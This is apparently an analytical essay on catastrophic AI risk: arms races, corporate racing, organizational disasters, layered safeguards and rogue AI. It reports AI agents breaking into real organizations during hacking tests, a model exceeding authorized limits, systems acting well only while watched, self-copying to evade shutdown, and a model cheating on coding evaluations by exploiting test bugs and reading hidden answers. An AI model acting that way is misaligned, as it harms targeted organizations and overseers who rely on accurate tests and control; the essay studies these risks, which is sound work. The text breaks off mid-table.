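In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on, although protocol called for treating it as an attack. He was right, and the cause was a rare malfunction. A better warning system might have detected the fault itself, so automation need not make such errors more likely. But an army that automates its response to save time removes the minutes in which somebody like Petrov could doubt the warning. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to declare that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

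Cyberwarfare raises similar problems. Documents leaked in 2014 showed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and some suggested that it might one day strike back by itself. Cyberattacks can also disrupt physical infrastructure. In 2015, Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. If AI helps attackers hide their identity, the country they attack might retaliate against the wrong country.

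The evidence on that last point is mixed. Anthropic was able to name a culprit for the 2025 espionage campaign, but only because the hackers used its service, which gave it records of their activity. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no company would have had those records.

More powerful weapons don't protect a country from its own mistakes. As Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, put it, "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

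### Companies

Companies race for customers, and the first product to reach the market is not always the safest. Hendrycks and colleagues give three examples from older industries.

In the 1960s, Ford was losing market share to foreign carmakers and planned to design and build a new car, the Pinto, in only 25 months. Ford's president at the time liked to say that "Safety doesn't sell". The Pinto reached customers ahead of schedule, but its gas tank was near the rear bumper and could explode in a rear collision. People burned to death, and a jury found Ford liable.

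While competing with Airbus, Boeing rushed out the 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of an existing airliner. It added software to make the plane more stable but didn't adequately test the software or train pilots, and two crashes within months killed 346 people.

The third example is the toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, which killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, which had cut spending on maintenance and training as profits fell.

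Bhopal fits the category less well than the others. Ford and Boeing were rushing to release products before rivals took the market, while Union Carbide was cutting costs at a struggling business. Competition may have reduced its profits, but a company can also neglect maintenance when it has no rivals, and accidents such as Challenger and Chernobyl happened under little competitive pressure.

These are also chosen cases, and they don't show that competition usually makes a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that flying has become much safer while airlines competed fiercely for passengers. Passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards, and accidents are expensive for everyone involved. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become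 safer over the decades, although some early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

Competition reduces safety when customers can't judge it or other people bear the harm, and it can increase safety when accidents quickly cost a company money. With AI, customers can see that a chatbot is rude, but they can't see how likely it is to help somebody make a weapon. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many uses and engineers don't understand well how it works. And an airline can learn from a crash, but nobody could improve their safety standards after a disaster that ended civilization.

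There was already some evidence in 2023 that AI companies behaved like Ford. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine that February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today". Within weeks, the chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things they could fix later. That is a reasonable way to develop a search engine, but whether it is reasonable for AI depends on whether the mistakes can be fixed later.

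### Automation and enfeeblement

Competition could also lead companies to give power to AI systems that work as intended. A company that can replace an employee with a cheaper and faster AI system has a strong reason to do so, and may have no choice once its rivals have. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses to one that tries to sell clothes made on manual looms. They think AI could differ from earlier machines, which mostly made workers more productive, because an AI agent with human-level abilities could do everything a worker does. It could also work all day and run as thousands of copies.

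Companies could automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and suggest they might make decades of progress in months. Progress would also depend on the computing power and time needed for experiments. But even a much smaller speedup would leave less time to test each new system, and companies would be reluctant to stop for tests if their rivals didn't.

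If this continued throughout the economy, it might lead to enfeeblement. People give a few tasks to AI because it's convenient. This makes the world faster and more complicated, so they need AI to deal with that too. Few people then have a reason to learn difficult skills, and eventually nobody understands civilization well enough to run it without machines. This could happen even if no AI system rebelled and the unemployed had plenty to live on.

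Each step is plausible, but the last one depends on people learning only what they have a practical reason to learn, and some people learn more than that. Governments could also pay people to maintain certain skills, much as armies train for wars they hope never to fight. Keeping control is harder. A person might understand what an automated bank or ministry is doing and still be unable to change it, because every alternative would be slower than what competitors are using.

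### Does natural selection favor selfish AIs?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes all of this as evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or even life. Individuals must differ from one another, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others.

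AI systems arguably meet all three conditions. Developers make many different systems, they base new ones on the most successful old ones, and useful systems get more copies and more imitators. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions that follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait evolves by natural selection if it varies, the variation can be retained, and the trait covaries with how much information an individual leaves behind, partly because the trait causes the difference. The causal requirement rules out coincidences, such as the best-selling models all happening to have short names.

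The argument's two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Hendrycks illustrates the second premise with two AI agents that work for rival companies. One has the rule "never break the law" and the other has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that would be profitable. It will tend to earn more, so companies will make more agents like it, even if nobody wants a criminal AI.

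Humans often cooperate because they can return favors or because they share genes with those they help. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would protect people from AI. A system that thinks hundreds of times faster than a person would have little to gain from a person's help, and its closest relatives would be other AIs.

Boudry and Friederich object that people select AI systems the way breeders select animals. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders wanted them to be. Boudry and Friederich think what matters is who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to make it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that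 it applies to AI, then relying on a narrower one (blind selection, with no breeder) to conclude that the resulting systems will be selfish.

They add that AI developers copy ideas from each other and make large changes all at once, whereas biological evolution typically proceeds through small changes within separate lines of descent. They also warn that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could likewise develop AI for combat.

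Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He thinks it makes little difference that people do the selecting, because competition limits what they can choose. A developer who breeds a harmless but less competitive AI will lose to one who doesn't. It may also be too late to select against a bad trait once people depend on the systems that have it. And training against deception can fail if a system learns to behave well only while its developers are watching.

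Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. This seems hasty, because a system that takes forbidden shortcuts when nobody checks can score higher than an honest one without being selfish. Developers who select for high scores will then select for shortcuts by mistake. Breeders select for traits they can see. Obedience is easy to see in a dog, but it may be much harder to see in a system that does a week's work in an hour.

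But Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly, even for an AI that puts people out of work with no concept of what a person is. Given his argument, competition will probably favor AIs that displace people, and could plausibly favor AIs that break rules without getting caught. The argument gives much weaker reasons to expect AIs that want to dominate, which is what Boudry and Friederich mostly deny.

They do agree on what would happen if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich compare this to animals that "go feral" and think such copying could be gravely dangerous. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes almost the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

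The disagreement since then has been about how close the second kind is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomed the paper but thought it exaggerated the danger. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

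Their best argument is probably that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape control, a point that TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports from the original paper. Suppose developers delete 99% of unauthorized copies, but only 90% of those with a trait that makes them harder to find. If the survivors multiply and the developers search again, copies with the trait become ten times as common relative to the others in each round. A trait that starts in one copy in a million will be in about half of them after six rounds. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. The argument only applies once unauthorized copies exist and can reproduce, so it's mainly a reason to make sure they never start reproducing.

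### The case for racing

Many people in government and industry accept that there is a race and think the right response is to win it. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view carefully before rejecting it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work.

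The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that at least one other country is racing to build it or soon will be. Whoever had sole control of AGI could use it to speed up their economy and technology, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. A country's security would then depend on who gets there first. If a rival dictatorship won, the result might be lasting totalitarian rule. This argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who worries about AI enabling permanent tyranny, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in their chapter on malicious use.

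There are other reasons to move quickly. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying it could also harm people. Researchers may need advanced AI to study how to control it, or even to do some of the research, in which case a slowdown would also delay safety work. And if AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months could become decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of this at first and still conclude that racing is a mistake, even for the likely winner. The winner could lose control of its own AGI, or a small group could seize it. Rapid changes might overwhelm institutions one after another, or people might gradually hand power to AI systems that do as they are told. Racing makes all of these outcomes more likely because it leaves less time for precautions. Doubting one of them gives little reason to doubt the rest.

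*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes an especially strong point about preventive war. If a country believes its rival is about to gain the power to dominate the world, it has a reason to attack first. A more convincing argument for racing therefore makes it more dangerous for a country to be seen winning.

They also doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate the others. Most importantly, they reject the idea that a rival's choice is fixed. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They think offers of cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, can change what an opponent does. A country that races also makes its rival more likely to race.

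This is a persuasive answer to anyone who treats the payoff table as fixed. It is less helpful to a government that has offered to cooperate and can't tell whether its rival has accepted. Hendrycks and colleagues think the best agreements would have strong verification and enforcement, and the case against racing is probably only as strong as the prospects for achieving both.

### What companies did in 2026

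Hendrycks and colleagues think unchecked racing is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, largely because they believe good intentions will give way under pressure. They give no calculation to support this view, but they offer OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed money to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later came to believe that it had to sell products too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the values of people at these companies "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

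Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits this prediction well. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The strongest team behaves very similarly in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when all teams know each other's capabilities, because the smaller its lead, the less safety it can maintain without falling behind.

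But companies did stop some work later in the year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

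These were real sacrifices for a company with strong competitors, so the claim that safety doesn't stand a chance is too strong. However, they all followed problems with OpenAI's own systems. A company that stops to repair a product is also protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits, as an airline does when it grounds a faulty plane. Giving up a lead because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared would be a harder test.

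Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to that in September. He had earlier argued that democracies needed to build powerful AI before authoritarian states did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

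Accepting evaluators is a fairly small burden for a company, and it can do so without waiting for anyone else. Slowing down is a much larger burden, and here the proposal depended on others doing the same. People in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way if they wanted to get out of it but didn't want to go first. One large competitor could also spoil the arrangement. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

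A government could force every company to slow down at once, but the US government showed no sign of wanting to. The Associated Press reported on September 29 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help each government tell an accident from an attack, which would make automatic retaliation less dangerous, but it would not require either country to slow its AI development.

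## Why are organizational failures separated from racing?

Hendrycks and colleagues give organizations a separate chapter because they think AI accidents would continue even if the AI race ended, since a company with no rivals can still make a disastrous mistake. If they are right, an agreement that slowed every developer down would still leave part of the danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues base this separation on four disasters in which, they say, competition was weak. In March 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the next month anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone on board. Three months later, a reactor blew up at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. The space race had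 largely died down by 1986, and the Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl reactor and the Sverdlovsk laboratory.

The people who investigated these disasters gave more complicated accounts, and those who investigated Challenger described a great deal of pressure.

### Challenger

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. On a cold morning, a joint in the right-hand booster failed and let burning gas escape. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* has a chapter on how overstretched NASA had become by then. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, which already strained its staff, yet it scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990.

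Challenger required about 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles. Many contract employees at the launch site worked at least 72 hours a week. NASA held Challenger's flight readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit, and inspectors found O-ring erosion on that mission's boosters only after the review.

Some of this pressure came from the owners of commercial satellites, to whom NASA had promised launch dates. The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch itself. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) blamed the schedule more directly, concluding that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee also accepted some responsibility on behalf of Congress, because both Congress and the administration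 had wanted "internationally competitive flight costs" in the near term. It thought NASA had been trying to turn itself into a "quasicompetitive business operation".

So Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong to describe the launch as a case with no competitive pressure. They partly concede this in the same passage, where they blame a culture that put keeping up the pace of launches ahead of safety.

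The standard history, sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization gets used to breaking its own safety rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains how this happened with the O-rings. Engineers added a heat-resistant putty and made repeated fixes, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk without anyone having to decide to gamble with the crew's lives.

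Vaughan looked for causes besides the schedule. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of her book for people who work on patient safety, lists two: knowledge stayed inside separate and rather secretive parts of the organization, and people explained away test results they didn't want. The Rogers Commission found a similar failure to share information. The officials who made the final decision didn't know that engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had continued to oppose the launch the night before, after their managers changed their minds.

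The House Committee on Science and Technology was less inclined to blame poor communication. It pointed out that NASA had briefed every level of shuttle management on the joint's flaws over several years. Nobody suggested grounding the fleet. NASA chose a 27-month repair program and kept flying in the meantime.

Vaughan still took production pressure seriously. A NASA history summarizes her view that overambitious goals and tight budgets had turned the technical culture of the Apollo years into a "culture of production". *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* argues that organizations compete for scarce resources even when they don't seek profit. In January 1986, NASA had little reason to fear that the Soviet Union would beat it to anything, but it still had to justify its budget.

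### Chernobyl

Hendrycks and colleagues say that an "inadequately prepared night shift crew" mishandled a safety test at Chernobyl. This is close to the explanation that Soviet experts gave in 1986. Their source for it is INSAG-7, a 1992 report in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers corrected their own earlier account and moved much of the blame to the reactor's designers. (Hendrycks and colleagues do mention design flaws later in the chapter.)

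According to the IAEA, the worst flaw was in the emergency shutdown system. Control rods slow a nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Chernobyl, most rods had graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water underneath. As the rod began to drop back in, the graphite displaced this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly make things worse, and the rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. The IAEA's advisers thought this effect was probably the final step in the disaster, though they accepted that nobody might ever know for certain.

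Engineers at a plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said he would correct the design, but he never did. Many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The operators had made mistakes too. They ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 and changed the procedure on the spot. They had also left the emergency cooling system off for about 11 hours. But several of the actions that Soviet experts called violations had broken no rule. The operators also had no convenient way to see the operating reactivity margin, a rough measure of how much control they had left. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each reading.

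Of the four examples, Chernobyl probably best supports Hendrycks and colleagues' separation of organizational failures from racing. The nearest thing to competitive pressure is speculation, mentioned in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, that the authorities had knowingly given up some safety to reduce operating costs. Even if that's true, saving money is different from trying to beat a rival. The chapter's main concept, "safety culture," also comes from Chernobyl. According to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the agency's advisers introduced the term in their first report on the accident.

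### Sverdlovsk and Three Mile Island

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) concluded in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the spores had escaped through the air from a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials had blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Of the 66 victims whose locations in early April the researchers could establish, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometers long that began at the facility. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed a wind blowing in that direction on April 2, just before people began to fall ill.

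Hendrycks and colleagues add that a procedural failure and poor maintenance caused the release. That may well be right, but nobody can tell from a map of victims how the spores got out.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also claims that the Sverdlovsk laboratory faced no significant competitive pressure, which is harder to accept. The Los Angeles Times (1994) described the laboratory as a covert military facility whose work may have violated the treaty against biological weapons. A country that runs a secret weapons program usually has an enemy in mind, so the case could easily have gone in the chapter on arms races. Rivalry may explain why people were handling anthrax there, but it doesn't explain why they let it escape. A laboratory that made only vaccines, as military officials said this one did, could have had the same leak.

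Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a yellow maintenance tag at Three Mile Island covered the lights showing the position of a valve in the emergency water supply, so the operators didn't notice that the valve was closed. This failure had nothing to do with competition between rivals.

### What is left of the argument

These cases support the claim that an organization can put itself under pressure when no rival is close behind, because it has promised too much or has too little money. They don't show that disasters happen without pressure.

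This matters for the joint international project that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as a remedy for racing. It would closely resemble NASA in the 1980s, with excellent engineers, no direct competitor, and politicians who fund the work and want results by a certain date. The project would remove one source of deadlines, but it would still need people prepared to halt work when they saw warnings like the O-ring data before the Challenger launch.

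### Can a careful organization avoid accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. The tag at Three Mile Island is an example of an unforeseen interaction. Engineers can't write a rule against every such combination because there are too many.

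On this view, adding safety devices has limited value because each one is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. For example, the control rods at Chernobyl, which were meant to prevent accidents, probably contributed to the disaster.

A rival school of researchers studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which operate dangerous technology with very few disasters. People who work in them look for small errors, report their own mistakes, rehearse for surprises and treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong. NASA, by contrast, treated each safe return as evidence that the O-ring joint was good enough.

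Hendrycks and colleagues accept Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable, and they recommend the habits of high-reliability organizations to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes. This is sensible, but it doesn't address where the two schools disagree. If an AI system is as tightly coupled as Perrow's worst cases, people won't have time to contain an accident, and the safest choice may be not to build the system.

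AI fits the first half of Perrow's description well, because engineers can't fully explain how their models work. A model can also perform very well for years while having a serious flaw that nobody knows about. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than people do, yet researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

Coupling depends more on how people use the system. If a model drafts letters and a person reads them before they go out, there is much more time to catch a mistake than if the same model runs code on the internet by itself. A developer can therefore make an AI system safer in Perrow's sense, without understanding it any better, by slowing it down and requiring approval for irreversible actions.

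The high-reliability school's work is less reassuring when applied to AI companies, because a carrier crew practices the same landing thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. AI companies also risk losing customers if they pause, which the navy does not when it suspends flights for a day. The habits that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend may therefore be hardest to maintain during a race, which makes their category of organizational risks depend partly on their category of AI race.

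NASA had two detailed investigations of the Challenger disaster to learn from, but it still lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Vaughan found that the culture of production had survived.

### Why four safeguards can fail together

Hendrycks and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Their safeguards for AI include safety culture, information security and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

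Suppose a company has four safeguards and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all four fail together with probability $0.1^4$, or once in 10,000. But suppose that something also disables all of them at once 1% of the time. With $n$ safeguards that each fail with probability $q$, and a shared cause with probability $c$, the chance that nothing works is

$$P = c + (1-c)q^n.$$

For the four safeguards, this comes to about 1.01%, or roughly one in 100. The shared cause makes a complete failure about a hundred times as likely, and adding more safeguards barely helps:

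| Number of safeguards | No shared cause | Shared cause 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 50 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 99 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 100 |

With four safeguards, on the other hand, halving the chance of the shared cause would almost halve the risk. A company that already has several layers should therefore focus on finding what they have in common. For example, if it uses the same model to do a job and to monitor the work, both could have the same blind spot.

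Schedule pressure is another shared cause. At NASA, the tests of the booster joint were inadequate, the safety office was weak, and managers at the final reviews relied on a faulty analysis. Schedule pressure made each of these failures more likely. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA's contracts mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule targets. It's also odd to count safety culture as one slice among several, because people in a weak culture will do worse red teaming and ignore more alarms.

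Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a safeguard that people made useless. They report that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to "00000000", according to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer. The article they cite is headlined "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'". Blair may have been right, but Hendrycks and colleagues should have mentioned the Air Force's denial.

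### Safety research that makes AI more dangerous

A company can also do a lot of safety research without becoming safer. Developers often train their models to give answers that users prefer. This makes the models less likely to write something offensive, which improves their results on a common measure of safety. But users also prefer intelligent answers, so the same training makes the models better at reasoning and writing code, which also helps people who want to do harm.

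Suppose a model helps with 2% of dangerous requests, and new training cuts this to 1% but makes each answer three times as useful to an attacker. The model's failure rate on refusals has halved, but the expected harm has risen by half. This invented example shows why Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to measure safety and general capabilities together, and to count only improvements in safety relative to capabilities. Work on detecting hidden behavior inside a model would count, since it doesn't help the model do anything new.

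The test can be too strict. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model anyway, a method that improves both safety and capabilities adds little danger and may still prevent some accidents. Its value depends on how much one company's work speeds up everyone else, which is difficult to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that a more capable model can be more reliable. But a company that had to show that safety improved relative to capabilities would at least have to measure both, and the researchers thought most organizations in 2023 relied on intuition.

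"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" uses the word "safetywashing" for exaggerating a commitment to safety. A company might advertise its concern for safety while employing very few people to work on it. It might also present an improvement in a model's reasoning as better adherence to human values, when the change has mostly made the model more capable.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes that at least 30% of a company's research scientists should work on safety. (The Center for AI Safety website says 30% of "all research staff", which is a different and probably larger group.) The paper cites an estimate that researchers published 50 papers on AI capabilities for each one on safety, which puts safety at about 2% of the total. The share of papers may differ from the share of researchers, but 30% would clearly have been a big change. A company could reach the target quickly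 by renaming some of its teams, a form of safetywashing, so the target means little unless outsiders can check what those teams do.

### Tests that reached real targets

AI companies had several organizational accidents in 2026. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests of their hacking skills. The earliest test was in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model, Mythos 5, had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta disclosed a misconfigured evaluation in August, and Google disclosed one in September.

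A hacking test is safe only if the model can't reach real targets. One wrong setting can remove that protection, and a fast model may do damage before anybody notices. Perrow had this type of small mistake with large effects in mind, although checking settings is also the type of routine that a high-reliability organization is good at.

These companies were all competing hard, so we can't tell from their accidents what would happen without a race. Haste might explain why nobody caught the mistakes in time, but a slower schedule would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to check for them.

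Anthropic's response was better than NASA's response to the damaged O-rings. Anthropic said in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. NASA did not ground the shuttle over the O-rings until a crew had died.

OpenAI's late notice of a breach of a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, raises a different problem, because an organization that doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords or look for stolen records. Delay can do much more harm in a worse accident. In Sverdlovsk, doctors didn't confirm anthrax until April 11, nine days after the spores probably escaped. At least 14 people had died by the end of April 10, according to the case records that Meselson and colleagues assembled. Health workers later gave antibiotics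 to patients' households, and they could have started sooner if the military had warned them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want every AI company to have a response plan that assigns roles in advance, including who communicates with whom. Even with a plan, companies may have a reason to delay reporting bad news, because it helps their competitors. A legal deadline for reporting would reduce the temptation to delay.

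### Who can say no?

Several of the other recommendations concern who makes decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a chief risk officer, who would review any decision to train a model or release it more widely, and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a fictional story to illustrate weak safety culture, but competition plays a part in it too. A company hires a chief risk officer only because regulations require it. She warns that the next model could help hackers, and the other executives reply that their competitors do much less. She signs off reluctantly, and later resigns without telling the public, because she has signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Terrorists then use the model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

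Independent assessments suggest that AI companies needed to improve considerably. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven of them in its *AI Safety Index*. The highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and no company got better than a D for existential safety. The grades are more than a year old and reflect a panel's judgment. An overall grade also doesn't show whether a risk officer could stop a release. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would be better able to find out.

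The White House accord of that month comes closer to the recommendations on auditing, and the Associated Press reported that it also covers a board committee. But these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could drop them if they became inconvenient.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that companies prove their plans are safe before going ahead, so a plan would stop if the evidence were unclear. Before the Challenger launch, engineers worried about the cold didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that it was unsafe to fly. Under the proposed rule, the managers would have needed enough data to show that it was safe, and they didn't have that either.

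## What makes an AI rogue, as opposed to misused or badly managed?

An O-ring fails in the cold whether or not an engineer is testing it, but Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI system might recognize a test, behave well until it was over, and then work against anyone who tried to correct it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes rogue AI as a risk unique to AI because the harm comes from the system's own goals. Oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up, but a rogue AI might also resist attempts to stop it, for example by making copies of itself in case somebody switched it off.

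A system can have goals in this sense without having feelings. It's enough that the best way to predict its behavior is to assume it is trying to bring something about. It may not need to be a superintelligence either. The abstract of the Overview refers to agents "far more intelligent than humans", but Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, describes only systems that may outperform humans in many tasks.

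One way to tell a rogue AI from a misused or badly managed one is to ask what would stop the harm. It's enough to stop the terrorist who is using a model, or to correct a sign that an engineer reversed in the code. A rogue AI would keep working toward the harmful result and might find a way around attempts to correct it. Laws and better management help less with this problem, which is more technical than the other three because developers don't understand the inside of a trained model well enough to determine its goals.

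Hendrycks and colleagues describe four mechanisms that could make an AI rogue. Proxy gaming and goal drift could give a system the wrong goal, while power-seeking and deception could prevent people from intervening.

### Proxy gaming

People often can't measure what they want from an AI system, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. Proxy gaming is when the system scores well on the proxy but fails at the goal.

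In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, but it scored more points than it could have by racing.

A good player is more likely than a bad one to circle the targets instead of finishing the race. Suppose, for illustration, that finishing earns 100 points, and circling the three targets earns 6 points every five seconds for three minutes. A boat that succeeds on 40% of its circuits earns about 86 points, so it would score more by racing. At 50% it earns 108 points, more than it would get for finishing. A small improvement in skill can therefore make the boat stop racing, even though the scoring hasn't changed. Hendrycks and colleagues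 likewise expect more intelligent systems to find more loopholes.

The paper's other main example is software that healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It treated a patient's recent healthcare costs as a sign of how ill they were. But providers spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software gave the same risk score to a white patient and a much sicker black patient. According to a 2019 study, it identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have.

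Hendrycks and colleagues explain both cases with Goodhart's law, which they summarize as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". More precisely, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The boat fits this well, but the software fits less well because costs were a biased measure of illness before anyone made them a target. The software also didn't search for loopholes, and its developers could have fixed it by choosing a better measure, so its failure was closer to an organizational mistake than to a rogue AI.

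There is now much better evidence from a far more capable system. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. The model exploited bugs in the tests and used methods that the tasks ruled out, such as getting at hidden answers. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same setup, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

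| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
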